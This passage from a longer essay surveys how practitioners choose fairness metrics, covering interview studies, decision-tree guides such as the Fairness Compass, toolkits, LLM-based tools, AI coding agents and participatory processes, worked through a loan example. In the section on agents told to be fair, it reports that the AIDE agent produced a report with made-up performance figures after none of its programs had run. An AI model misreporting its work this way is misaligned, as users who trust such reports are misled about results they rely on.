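In the loan example, the same idea allows the bank to charge group B much more interest than group A. Suppose each loan is $100, the bank loses the whole amount when someone defaults, and each borrower in group A who repays also pays $20 in interest. The bank loses $800 on group A and earns 48 × $20 = $960, a loss ratio of 83%. It loses $1,400 on group B, so to get the same ratio it needs $1,680 in interest from the 24 borrowers who repay, or $70 each. Reliable borrowers in group B then pay three and a half times as much interest as those in group A, and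 the bank still approves fewer people in group B. A lender could defend this as charging for risk, but someone who has always repaid might not think it fair.

Investors also influenced what these companies did. Many of the lenders were startups losing money, and some said they had to meet growth targets or concentrate on easier-to-reach customers. Only one of the 25 participants named a metric, even though they may have been unusually willing to discuss fairness, since more than 160 people had been invited to take part.

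### Choosing what to predict

All these interviews depend on what practitioners think of as a fairness question, so they may not mention decisions they regard as purely technical, even if those decisions affect who gets a loan. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, instead draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team.

The team was working on a project for a business that sold car dealers "leads", the contact details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted to finance a car. The business wanted to provide better leads, but a model can't predict whether a lead is better until someone defines "better". The staff considered several definitions, including whether a dealer would finance the person and whether the person's credit score was high enough. What they could predict depended partly on the data they could get.

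Each possibility raises a different moral problem. If dealers have been prejudiced, a model that predicts their decisions will learn the prejudice. A model that predicts credit scores avoids copying the dealers directly, but it excludes people with low scores who would have kept up their payments. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely consider morality explicitly when making such choices. They tend to decide on practical grounds, such as what is feasible and what the business wants.

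This matters for fairness metrics because most of them compare a model's decisions with the outcome it was built to predict. Suppose the bank in the loan example builds a model that perfectly predicts who will make every payment on time, instead of who will repay in the end. Of the people who would repay, 6 of the 60 in group A and 10 of the 30 in group B would be late at least once.

| | Group A | Group B |
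|---|---|---|
| Would repay in the end | 60 | 30 |
| Would make every payment on time, and so are approved | 54 | 20 |
| Share of on-time payers approved | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all eventual repayers approved | 90% | 67% |

The model makes no mistakes in predicting the new target, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. But under the old target, it turns away a third of the people in group B who would have repaid, compared with a tenth in group A. A developer who joined the project after the bank chose the new target could run all three tests and find nothing wrong.

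The phone-based lenders faced the same choice. They could try to predict defaults, late payments or profit, and several aimed for "lifetime value," an estimate of the revenue from a customer minus the costs. A customer who pays late but pays a lot of interest might count as a bad risk if the lender predicts late payments and as a good customer if it predicts profit.

Passi and Barocas observed only one team, and another company might discuss the moral side of its targets more openly. They also had to decide which meetings and conversations mattered. But they could watch a choice develop over months, while someone in a one-hour interview is likely to remember only the final version and describe it as more deliberate than it was.

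### Comparison with earlier surveys

The best-known earlier research is a 2019 paper by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues, who interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. As Boufaied and colleagues summarize it, researchers focused on ways to remove bias from algorithms, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting better data and checking systems when they had little demographic information. Carmine Ferrara and colleagues later surveyed 117 practitioners for a 2024 paper, which Boufaied and colleagues cite among several that found that fairness came second to a project's main goals.

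Some things have changed since 2019. All 11 recommender-system practitioners interviewed in 2022 said their companies had a fairness team, under various names. Chatbots and image generators have added new problems. In the 2025 interviews, one participant worried about AI-generated images in the data, and another said that large language models always show unfairness. A third tested a chatbot by giving it the same query from Christian and Muslim users, and considered it fair if the results were equal. This test is close to individual fairness, since religion isn't supposed to affect the results. It would not show whether the answers were equally useful to both groups.

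Data is still a problem. When Boufaied and colleagues asked what made fairness difficult, 12 participants mentioned data and only four mentioned unclear definitions and metrics. We can't use these figures to measure progress since 2019, because the two groups of researchers interviewed different kinds of people and asked different questions. Repeating the 2019 survey with a similar sample would be much more informative.

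### Training or working conditions

If practitioners rarely choose a fairness definition deliberately, it may be because they don't know how or because their jobs don't let them. The second explanation seriously challenges the case for training. If the real obstacles are deadlines, missing data, and managers who reward other things, a course in moral philosophy would not change them.

Some of the best evidence of organizational influence comes from people who already understand fairness metrics. The data science manager computed more of them than anyone else in the 2025 interviews, but still left fairness out when it conflicted with a deadline. Smith's experts knew the definitions and the objections to them, but managers or business targets often determined the outcome. Holstein and colleagues had similarly found that incentives for fairness work best when they come from senior leadership.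 *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) also cites research showing that organizational factors help explain why teams don't use fairness tools as their designers intended.

The engineers at large companies dealt with both a legal team and a fairness team. They praised the legal team, whose rules were clear and arrived early. They found the fairness team's advice harder to follow, and could often ignore it. The engineers' training can't explain the difference, because the same people worked with both teams. Part of the explanation may be that the legal team's questions were easier, since it is simpler to stop using a feature than to decide what equal treatment of sellers means. Clear rules and authority probably helped too.

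Missing data is an even clearer case. A developer who doesn't know which applicants belong to which group can't calculate any of the four rates in the loan example for each group, however well they understand the moral arguments. Training might help the developer explain why the company should collect the data, but someone else would have to approve the collection.

However, working conditions don't explain everything. Someone who thinks an accurate model must be fair would probably use extra time to make the model more accurate. Several engineers at large companies also didn't understand the fairness team's terms. One had no time to read the research, so working conditions contributed to that engineer's lack of knowledge.

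Incentives can also depend on moral judgments. One engineer said that the harm from a previous employer's platform wasn't bad enough to justify spending half the team's time on it. This may have been right, but it is a judgment about how much harm matters and to whom, which moral philosophy is supposed to help with. A manager who made the same judgment would set the whole team's priorities. So if working conditions are the main obstacle, that may be a reason to train managers rather than to abandon training.

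The obstacles people report also depend on the question they are asked. When Boufaied and colleagues asked about the challenges of applying fairness, only one participant mentioned lack of time. When they asked about trade-offs with deadlines and other goals, 16 participants said that fairness wasn't a factor in the decision. People may be so used to their deadlines that they don't think of them as an obstacle.

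Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and concluded that the problem is structural. This is weak evidence, because only six of the 26 participants had at least six years of experience. The interviewers also didn't ask whether anyone had studied ethics, and years of experience are a poor substitute for that information. The researchers themselves recommend training, along with clearer guidelines and routine checks.

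My best reading of the evidence would be too simple if it named a single cause.

Among experts at large companies, lack of authority seems to matter more than lack of knowledge, but in small teams that confuse fairness with accuracy, lack of knowledge is at least as important. None of these studies compared people with and without training in the same organization, under the same deadlines and with the same data, which would be necessary to separate the two causes properly.

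## Guides, toolkits and AI agents, and tests of them

A developer with no philosopher to consult and no time for a course can use a guide that selects a fairness metric based on answers to a few questions. Fairness toolkits then calculate the metric, and AI agents can build the whole model from a short written request. These aids save a lot of work, but developers must still make the hardest moral judgments themselves when they answer a guide's questions. When researchers told one AI agent to be fair without specifying how, it never measured fairness.

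### The Fairness Compass on the loan example

The Fairness Compass is a decision tree whose questions about a project lead to a single fairness definition. Ruf and Detyniecki introduced it in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) while working at the insurance company AXA.

The developer starts by saying whether the bank has a policy of boosting an underprivileged group. If it does, that leaves only definitions that equalize how often each group gets a loan, and the developer chooses between equal numbers and equal proportions. For example, if ten women and two men apply for a job, an employer could interview two of each, or five women and one man. The bank has the same number of applicants from each group, so both options require equal approval rates.

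A developer can look up whether a policy exists, but the tree has no step for the moral question of whether the bank ought to have one. If nobody at the bank has ever discussed the matter, the developer truthfully answers no and moves on.

The base rates are 60% and 30%, so the developer must next decide whether the definition should reflect this difference or treat the groups as equal. Ruf and Detyniecki recommend treating them as equal if the difference comes from bad data or from past discrimination that the system should make up for. In both cases, the resulting definition is again equal approval rates.

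Here the developer needs the judgment that the tree was supposed to supply. Economists could perhaps estimate how much of the gap comes from discrimination, but an estimate would not settle whether a lender should be the one to make up for it. Ruf and Detyniecki take this question from the 2016 paper by Sorelle Friedler and two co-authors. That paper's defense of statistical parity lacks a moral premise, which the developer has to supply.

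If the definition should reflect the different base rates, the developer must say whether the bank can find out the true outcomes. A hospital can do a biopsy to learn whether a tumor is malignant. The bank sees outcomes only for its 94 approved applicants, so it can check predictive parity from its own records, but not true or false positive rates. When reliable outcomes are missing, Ruf and Detyniecki recommend definitions that don't use them, such as statistical parity. Yet when they discuss lending, they assume that the outcomes are available. A strict answer about whether outcomes are available therefore leads to a different definition than a relaxed one.

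If the developer decides that the records are good enough, the next choice is between precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, and recall, the true positive rate. As a rule of thumb, Ruf and Detyniecki emphasize precision when a positive decision punishes people and recall when it helps them, and they suggest recall for loans. This assumes that a loan helps everyone who gets it, which may not be true of people who default.

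Finally, the developer says whether the system produces a score or a yes-or-no decision, and which errors matter most for fairness. To help decide which errors matter most, Ruf and Detyniecki suggest writing the benefits and harms of each outcome into the confusion matrix. This is good advice, but it amounts to setting the utility weights in the four-component framework, which is one of the hardest moral choices a developer faces.

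The table shows where some sets of answers lead, assuming that the system makes yes-or-no decisions.

| The developer's answers | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has a policy of boosting group B | Statistical parity | 56% | 38% |
| No policy, base rates matter, precision | Predictive parity | 86% | 63% |
| No policy, base rates matter, recall, refusing good borrowers is the worst error | Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% |
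| No policy, base rates matter, recall, approving defaulters is the worst error | Predictive equality (equal false positive rates) | 20% | 20% |
| No policy, base rates matter, recall, both errors matter | Equalized odds | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |

Two developers who agree on every fact could end up in different rows. The bank's classifier would fail in the first two rows and pass in the other three.

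### Good intentions and the wrong branch

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, applies the same tree to a bank to show how good intentions can lead to a harmful result. A developer who wants to widen access to credit answers that there is a policy, prefers equal proportions and gets statistical parity. But a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues found that lending on this basis can leave the disadvantaged group worse off in the long run, because more of its members get loans they can't afford. Buijsman then changes the answers to say that there is no policy, the bank learns who defaults, recall matters more than precision, and false positives are the worst error. These answers lead to predictive equality, which he considers the right definition for the case.

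The second path is better for group B, but the protection it gives is limited. If the bank raised group B's approvals from 38 to 56 by picking refused applicants at random, the group's false positive rate would rise from 20% to about 43%. Predictive equality rules this out as long as group A's rate stays at 20%. But the bank's original classifier also satisfies predictive equality, and it gives loans to 14 people in group B who default, compared with 8 in group A. A developer who cares about how many people in each group default could answer every question carefully and still miss this difference.

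Buijsman concludes that a decision tree needs a theory of justice to explain why one answer is better than another and to check whether the result does what the developer intended. He proposes using Rawls's theory to focus on the most vulnerable group and on the measure that affects that group most. His proposal gives clearer advice than the tree, but only to people who accept Rawls's theory.

Ruf and Detyniecki present the Compass as a way to structure the decision and record the reasons for it, and don't claim that it makes the moral choice. Their online version lets a team highlight its path through the tree and attach an argument to each step, which would help at the many organizations that don't document their fairness requirements. *FairCompass* (2023), which describes auditing software built on the Compass, warns that believing the tree's conclusions are always correct can do harm.

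*Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021), by the creators of the Compass, expressed confidence that robust solutions would arrive soon and assumed for the sake of argument that a commonly accepted decision tree already existed. Several trees with different questions are now available.

### Shorter and longer trees

Aequitas, a toolkit for checking models for bias, comes with a simpler rule. *Aequitas* (2018) distinguishes assistive decisions, which give people extra help, from punitive ones, which hurt people who receive them by mistake. For assistive decisions, developers compare false negative rates and false omission rates (in lending, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid). For punitive decisions, they compare false positive rates and false discovery rates (in lending, the share of approved applicants who default).

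Which group the bank seems to treat unfairly depends on whether the developer thinks loans help or harm people. A loan looks assistive. The bank's false negative rate is 20% in both groups, but its false omission rate, the share of refused applicants who deserved a loan, is 27% in group A and 10% in group B. By this measure the bank is unfair to group A. However, a loan that someone can't repay can do serious harm, so another developer might apply the punitive rule. The false positive rates are equal, but the false discovery rate is 14% in group A and 37% in group B, so the bank now seems unfair to group B.

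Calculating every metric doesn't avoid the problem of choosing one. The Aequitas team ran their metrics on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute and found some bias toward specific groups on every metric they considered. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics*, the documentation for another toolkit, also distinguishes assistive from punitive models but warns that the choice of metric "cannot be fully automated."

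The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains a testing toolkit from Singapore, adapted the Aequitas tree into three questions:

1. What does the user consider fair: equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions?
2. Whose treatment is the user most concerned about?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

In the foundation's hiring example, the user cares most about correct predictions and about qualified people getting the job, and a person makes the final decision, so the tree recommends equal true positive rates. The third question has a factual answer, but the first is almost the question the user came to the tree to answer. The guide is for beginners, yet its glossary swaps two definitions. It defines the false negative rate as the share of actual negatives that are misclassified, and the false positive rate as the share of actual positives that are misclassified.

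Carnegie Mellon University has an interactive version of the tree, also called the Fairness Tree. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?* suggests that users who get stuck on a question follow one branch to a definition, go back and try the other branch, and then pick the definition they prefer. These users are choosing between the definitions directly, and the tree only helps them find the candidates.

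Guides with more questions still include moral ones. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) has a flowchart with twelve criteria. Some are technical, such as whether the cutoff is fixed or the data set is balanced. Others require the developer to judge whether the data is biased or false positives matter more than false negatives.

### Guides that give reasons

Hertweck and Heitz's *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) is a guide for data scientists that doesn't use a decision tree. They cite experiments showing that people take time to understand confusion matrices, so they describe each metric by which people it compares and on what rate, then explain what would justify using it.

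They give two conditions for statistical parity. Unjust circumstances must have caused the relevant differences between the groups, and enforcing parity must not harm the group that is already worse off. The second condition, which has no equivalent in the Compass, would have exposed the mistake in Buijsman's example because it requires the developer to ask what the extra loans would do to group B.

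A relaxed version, conditional statistical parity, requires equal approval rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as credit history. Hertweck and Heitz use an example from Binns to show how this can go wrong. If lenders are more lenient with men who pay late, women will repay more often than men with the same credit history, so approving both at the same rate disadvantages the women.

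Equalized odds is appropriate if the true outcome justifies the decision and the records of that outcome are unbiased. The people affected don't have to be responsible for the outcome. For example, a hospital may reserve a treatment for patients it will cure, even though nobody deserves blame for being incurable.

Predictive parity is the hardest to justify. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing repayment rates as a test for discrimination. If a bank lends to men with at least a 30% chance of repaying but requires 70% from women, the women who get loans will repay more often. But unequal repayment rates don't prove that the bank used different cutoffs. In Hedden's coin example, predictive parity failed even though everyone faced the same cutoff. Hertweck and Heitz think predictive parity might suit a personal warning, such as telling a customer that renting a Ferrari would be dangerous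 for them. People who get the warning have reason to expect a higher risk, which affects what they can complain about if they rent the car anyway.

The guide gives developers better reasons than the Compass does, but it doesn't give them a final answer. Hertweck and Heitz say that the philosophical literature isn't developed enough to give concise rules for when to use each metric. Their guide also considers only fairness to the people the system makes decisions about, so it doesn't help a bank weigh fairness against profit.

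A later procedure, from Baumann and Heitz's *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022), covers the steps from the moral choice to the finished system. The developer first specifies three of the four components: utility, the relevant groups and the claim differentiator. A table then matches these answers to a metric, and an optimization method finds the decision rule that best serves the bank's goals while satisfying that metric. Baumann and Heitz say that developers usually have no training in solving ethical problems and so are unsure how to derive a definition. Their procedure makes the derivation much easier, but developers still have to solve ethical problems in the first three steps.

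Another approach is to score each model on several moral principles. Buijsman describes a method by Loi and Christen that uses six, including avoiding discrimination on features people can't choose, maximizing total benefit and giving priority to the worst-off. The developer weights each principle by how likely they think it is to be true. Suppose one model scores −50 on discrimination and 0 on total benefit, while another scores 0 and −40. If the developer considers the two principles equally likely, the second model wins by −20 to −25. If they assign 40% to the discrimination principle and 60% to total benefit, the first model wins by −20 to −24. Buijsman objects that the method has no principled way to set these weights. He also suspects that choosing between moral principles in general is harder than deciding which error is worse in a particular case. That seems right, since few developers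 could defend choosing 40% over 50%.

Recommender systems need a different kind of guide because the standard definitions often don't fit them. Over several rounds, Smith and co-authors designed a decision framework for practitioners. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes the framework as identifying the most appropriate category of fairness metrics. Identifying a category is a more modest goal than naming one definition, and it probably suits engineers who write their own metrics.

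Selection questions can also be part of the software that builds a model. *MANILA* (d'Aloisio, 2025) presents a web application for people who know machine learning but not fairness. Users set up experiments in a form, which includes questions that help them select metrics from the toolkit AI Fairness 360. The application then tries every compatible combination of the models and bias-reducing methods they have selected, and reports the best one.

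In the form, the user also chooses how to combine the metrics into one number, and this affects which model counts as best. A model that scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.60 for fairness has a higher ordinary average than one that scores 0.74 for both (0.75 against 0.74). But its harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores, is lower (0.72 against 0.74). A user could easily treat this choice as a statistical setting and not realize that it determines how much unfairness a gain in accuracy can offset.

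To evaluate MANILA, d'Aloisio reproduced three published experiments and got statistically similar results without writing any code, while the originals took almost 200 lines. This shows that the software works, but a test of whether it helps people was planned and not yet run.

### How people use toolkits

Fairness toolkits make metrics much easier to calculate, but a long list of metrics can be a problem. AI Fairness 360 advertises more than 71 metrics. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains that statistical parity can be the easiest of its metrics to implement. It also explains that the metric depends on assumptions, such as that the data doesn't represent the world well, but a developer in a hurry might not read that part.

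*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), by Wesley Deng and colleagues, was the first in-depth test with industry practitioners. Eleven practitioners thought aloud while they tried to use Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and the team surveyed another 56 people to see whether the findings applied more widely. According to the review *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), Deng's team found a gap between what the toolkits offered and what practitioners needed, and beginners struggled to use them. Participants wanted the toolkits to include better material for learning about fairness.

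When participants think aloud, researchers can see where they get stuck, which is harder in an ordinary interview. But 11 participants are too few to show how common a difficulty is, and the toolkits may have improved since the study.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, asked whether toolkits make developers think harder about harm or encourage them to tick a box. They had 30 practitioners with varied backgrounds develop a model, and compared how they worked with and without toolkits. The toolkits had good and bad effects, and human and organizational factors strongly influenced how people used them. This fits the interviews in which experts who understood the metrics still had to work within business targets. A toolkit can prompt a developer to check for a gap in error rates, but a developer who treats that check as the whole job may never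 ask whether the system should exist or whether its target makes sense. Balayn and colleagues were interested in the harms these questions can reveal because fairness metrics don't cover them.

In a newer test, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a tool called FairAware with human resources experts and tried it on people without technical training, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. They measured how well participants understood the metrics, how well participants thought they understood them, how much mental effort the task took, and how accurately participants identified biases. They concluded that non-experts can use such tools to identify biases, but that the tools need built-in checks on understanding before people use them to make higher-stakes decisions.

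Measuring understanding is better than measuring students' confidence, which most evaluations of ethics courses relied on. However, identifying a bias is easier than choosing a fairness definition. A job seeker might see that men and women are selected at different rates and still not know whether those rates should be equal.

### FairAgent's suggestions

Some software suggests a fairness metric to the user. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a web application built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. After a user uploads a data set, FairAgent checks it for missing values and correlations, then suggests which columns are sensitive and which one to predict. It also suggests a fairness metric and a method for reducing bias, then trains the predictive model. The user can accept or replace the suggestions.

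Dai and colleagues explain that FairAgent's language model takes into account what the columns mean, common fairness concerns and historical patterns of discrimination, but they give no rule for how these lead to, say, equalized odds rather than statistical parity. A developer who used the Compass could at least retrace the path and find the answer that determined the result. FairAgent gives the developer a suggestion that may be sensible but is hard to examine, and someone without expertise has little reason to reject it.

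The experiments tested a later step, since Dai and colleagues chose the metric themselves, either statistical parity or equalized odds. They required the gap between groups to be about 0.05, and used five language models and two standard data sets, the incomes of 48,842 people and the exam results of about 27,000 law students. FairAgent met the target within the allowed tolerance every time. But with statistical parity and one training method, accuracy on the law students' data was 72.5% with one language model and about 90% with the other four. Dai and colleagues also write that users could easily add other metrics such as statistical parity, apparently without noticing that they had just tested it under its other name, demographic parity.

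These results show that FairAgent can enforce a definition once someone has chosen it, but not whether its suggestions are good. Researchers could test the suggestions by giving it cases where experts agree that a metric would be harmful, such as equal treatment rates for a drug that hurts some patients, and checking whether it suggests that metric.

### AI agents told to be fair

Machine learning engineering agents take over even more of the work. Given raw data and a written request, they write code for a model, run it and keep revising the code to improve the model's predictions. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two of these agents, AIDE and Amazon's more recent MLZero. The request came from an imaginary dermatologist who wanted a model to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones.

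The agents got more than 17,000 images with labels for skin tone. Richter and colleagues renamed and shuffled the columns to make the agents less likely to rely on memorized solutions. They tested the finished models on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. They measured fairness by the gap in AUC between the skin-tone groups with the best and worst results.

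The request had four versions, each more detailed than the last, and each agent ran seven times with each version, for 56 runs in total.

| Request | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the lesions | No fairness metric, and no use of the skin-tone labels | No attempt to improve fairness, though about half the programs used skin tone as an input |
| Also be fair toward skin tone | No fairness metric, and no use of the skin-tone labels | Skin tone as an input, and extra weight for some diagnoses regardless of skin tone |
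| Also minimize the AUC gap between light and dark skin without hurting overall performance | 3 of 7 programs measured fairness correctly and tried to improve it | Much the same as before, but two programs reported AUC for each group |
| Also consider methods such as giving some groups more weight | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 gave images different weights by skin tone |

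The extra detail changed the code but didn't reliably make the models fairer. AIDE often gave more weight to images of less common skin tones, yet AUC for the darkest skin was often close to what guessing would give. Changing the weights can't help much if a model has learned almost nothing useful about a group. Every model the agents built had an AUC at least 10 points below that of a panel of three dermatologists. Programs written by human experts also did better than the agents' models on accuracy and fairness. The results varied a lot from run to run, so a user who tried an agent once could easily get an unusually good or bad model.

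Some failures were unrelated to fairness. Because of a bug in AIDE, some runs finished without successfully executing any of the programs it had written, but AIDE still produced a report with made-up performance figures. Richter and colleagues had to repair AIDE, which the dermatologist in their scenario probably couldn't have done, and the dermatologist might have believed the report.

The second request is the most relevant to choosing a fairness definition because it left fairness undefined. AIDE didn't choose a definition. In the third request, the researchers had already chosen one, so AIDE's three better programs show only that it could sometimes follow a definition it was given. The researchers' choice is also open to question, because AUC summarizes performance over all possible cutoffs. Two groups can have the same AUC even though doctors miss more cancers in one of them at the cutoff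 a clinic uses, and a patient would probably care more about the missed cancers.

Both agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, mainly GPT-4.1, and the experiment covered only one medical task. Newer models are much better at programming, so they would probably avoid many of the technical errors, and they might well measure fairness after a simple request to be fair. But to measure it, an agent must choose between equal AUC, equal true positive rates and many other definitions, and better programming doesn't settle that choice. Testing newer models with the second request would show how they make it.

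### A rule for code written by AI

In simpler systems, a language model can write the decision rule directly, without training a model on past cases. For *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Rabbi, Ling and colleagues collected 343 programming tasks of this kind, such as deciding who is suitable to be a journalist. Each person's record contains relevant facts, like their field of study, and sensitive ones, like gender. A program counts as biased if changing only a sensitive attribute changes its decision. In one example, the program required a journalism degree and also excluded transgender people.

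The four language models Rabbi and colleagues tested, all fairly old by now, produced biased programs between 28% and 61% of the time. Asking for fairness often raised that share. When GPT-3.5 was asked to think step by step and consider the conditions carefully to ensure fairness, its share of biased programs rose from 61% to 73%. The researchers also tested a team of AI agents with separate roles, such as writing requirements and testing the code. Telling every agent to consider fairness raised the team's share of biased programs from 24% to 31%. The researchers suspect that each agent left the problem to the others. They ran each task only once in that test, and the difference was fewer than 20 programs, so part of it could be chance.

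Their solution, the Fairness Monitor Agent, replaces the general request with a specific rule. Before any code is written, one agent reads the task and labels every attribute "required" or "restricted". Under its closed-world rule, any attribute that the task doesn't explicitly require is restricted. Rabbi and colleagues chose this default because a program that is wrongly denied an attribute, such as income in a task about financial aid, won't work properly and another agent can find the fault, whereas a program that is wrongly allowed to use religion may run normally and discriminate. After the code is written, other agents check it against these labels and rewrite it, for up to three rounds.

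With GPT-3.5, the share of biased programs fell from 48% to 17% after three rounds, and the score for using the right attributes rose from 76% to 84%. Gender, race and religion almost disappeared as sources of bias, but bias by employment status fell only from 22% to 17%. Rabbi and colleagues think the reviewing agent treated employment status as legitimate because it is related to income. The agent may sometimes have been right to do so, since the benchmark itself lists "employee status" among the relevant facts for tasks about social benefits, and a program that pays unemployment benefits has to check whether people have jobs.

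The closed-world rule works partly because Rabbi and colleagues had already defined fairness for the agents as keeping sensitive attributes from affecting the decision. This is a reasonable default for many simple programs, but it doesn't address the conflict in the loan example. The bank could fully satisfy the rule by removing group membership from its classifier and still approve 56% of group A and 38% of group B. Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also misses proxies, such as a postal code that reveals a person's ethnicity. The rule would also stop the bank from using separate cutoffs to give the groups equal approval rates, unless the task explicitly required them.

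The rule therefore gives a lot of power to whoever writes the task description. In the benchmark, age is relevant to tasks about licenses, where a minimum age often makes sense. But if a bank manager wrote that loans were only for people under 60, the Fairness Monitor Agent would class age as required, and the agents that repair the code would add the age limit if the programmer had left it out.

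## Processes that share the choice, and trials of them

When developers use a guide or an AI agent, one person still decides what fairness means. Several researchers propose having a group decide instead, which may include the people a system affects. Trials show that people with no background in AI can discuss fairness metrics seriously, and that their choices differ from the ones experts usually make. The trials don't show that the resulting decisions are better, and someone still has to turn the group's choices into one rule.

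### An agreement that lasts as long as the system

In *Fairness*, Curto and Comim (2023) start from the view that no single interpretation of fairness suits every machine learning system. They want developers to reach an agreement with stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, and to revise it for as long as the system is in use.

The process has nine steps, numbered from 0. In step 0, the development team studies the legal and social setting, makes a preliminary assessment of the system's impact and identifies the stakeholders, including groups vulnerable to discrimination. The team and the stakeholders together agree on the system's fairness goals. If they conclude that nobody needs the system, the company shouldn't build it.

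In steps 1 to 3, the team documents users' needs, lists the risks of bias and invites stakeholders to design sessions. It then checks the data (step 4), builds the model (step 5) and tests for each risk separately (step 6). At launch (step 7), the company publishes indicators of whether the system meets the agreed objectives. The team then monitors the system (step 8) and repeats the process for every revision.

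All this produces a public record of objectives and trade-offs, but Curto and Comim don't explain how a group gets from an objective to a formula or a threshold. They do say that, whatever the stakeholders agree, the results should at least satisfy statistical parity and "negative dominance", which they illustrate by saying that black applicants shouldn't make up the majority of those rejected for a job. The bank in the loan example fails both tests. It refuses 44 people from group A and 62 from group B, so group B makes up 58% of those refused.

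The two tests can also conflict. If 200 people from group B and 100 from group A applied, equal approval rates would give group B two thirds of the refusals. The minimum also settles much of what the stakeholders are meant to decide. If they preferred equal opportunity because they thought bad loans hurt borrowers, the minimum would override that preference.

Curto and Comim warn that powerful participants may dominate and that companies may consult people just to look good. They say developers should plan for differences in power before inviting anyone, with expert advice if necessary. They count participation as effective only if the company meets the agreed objectives and the stakeholders are satisfied with how they took part. These are sensible safeguards, but the company still picks the stakeholders and pays for the process. Nobody had tried the process when Curto and Comim proposed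 it.

### Hazards in a hiring process

Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapt a method that safety engineers use to find dangerous conditions before anyone gets hurt. People who know the process work with experts on fairness through four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the process, with everyone involved and every decision.
2. Look at each part for ways it could treat people unfairly.
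3. Rate each hazard's impact, from "none" to "critical", and its likelihood, from "rare" to "systemic", and combine the two into a level of risk.
4. Propose changes that would prevent, detect or make up for the unfair result.

Broccia and colleagues tried the method on hiring at a European manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a new school of a Swiss university. One human resources employee at the manufacturer and two at the school described how hiring worked. Two researchers then did the analysis, and the human resources staff commented on the results.

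The two researchers found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. Each first worked alone, and only 7 of the 15 and 6 of the 14 appeared on both lists. Either one alone would have missed at least two hazards at each organization, and in one case six. This is fairly good evidence that a second analyst helps, at least with finding problems.

A fairness metric would miss many of the hazards. The manufacturer could fill a job with an internal candidate without considering anyone else, and comparing selection rates among applicants leaves out people who never had the chance to apply. At the school, job seekers might gain an advantage by preparing with the same language model that the school used to write its interview questions.

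The staff accepted most of the hazards and corrected others. The school's staff rejected the claim that nobody oversaw the process, since one of them already had to ensure that every professorship went through the proper approvals. The manufacturer's director agreed that a CV's format could sway reviewers, but refused to introduce a standard application form because it would feel like "policing" people at the first contact.

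Fairness Hazard Analysis produces a list of changes, such as independent reviews and scoring guides, rather than a fairness definition or threshold, but its rating step still requires a moral judgment. Suppose a team at the bank is rating the gap between approval rates of 56% and 38%. If the team thinks the difference in repayment justifies the gap, it rates the impact as "none", and the method assigns no risk however often the gap occurs. A team that blames past discrimination could rate the same gap "high" and "systemic", which makes the risk critical.

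Broccia and colleagues haven't tested how consistently people make these ratings. In the case studies, they proposed changes for every hazard, so the ratings didn't affect which hazards they addressed. No job candidates took part, and the researchers didn't measure whether their proposals made hiring fairer.

### Negotiating a metric

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which people choose a fairness metric directly. EARN stands for "explain, ask, review and negotiate". Each person first has an individual session with software that explains eight metrics through plain definitions, charts and individual cases. They name their three favorite metrics, say how much unfairness they would tolerate, and give their reasons. They then meet in teams to review the metrics and agree on one, or define their own.

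Eighteen people without an AI background tried this with a credit-rating model trained on a well-known German data set of 1,000 people. Seven ranked conditional statistical parity (equal approval rates among people with, say, similar jobs) first. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, which measures whether each person gets the same prediction as the five most similar people. (Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first.) Nobody ranked ordinary statistical parity first.

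The researchers placed people with similar preferences in different teams, so that each team would have something to negotiate, and asked for unanimous decisions.

- Team 1 voted until two metrics were left, then split three to three. After a discussion, it decided to use conditional statistical parity first and counterfactual fairness when someone complained.
- In Team 2, everyone defended their own list and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It finally agreed to combine conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness and consistency.
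- Team 3, which had one member absent, held a debate that a few people dominated. It chose the same two metrics as Team 1 in the opposite order.

All three teams reached an agreement without help from the researchers, which is encouraging. But they did so by combining metrics that can conflict. Suppose the bank approves women less often than men with the same employment history. It could equalize the rates by giving women a lower cutoff, but then some of the rejected men would have gotten a loan if they had been women, which violates counterfactual fairness. Under Team 1's rule, each of these men would have a valid complaint. A member of Team 1 had made nearly the same objection to group metrics during the discussion.

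The teams also had to negotiate only the metric, so they never settled how large a gap would make the model unfair.

### A different metric for each feature

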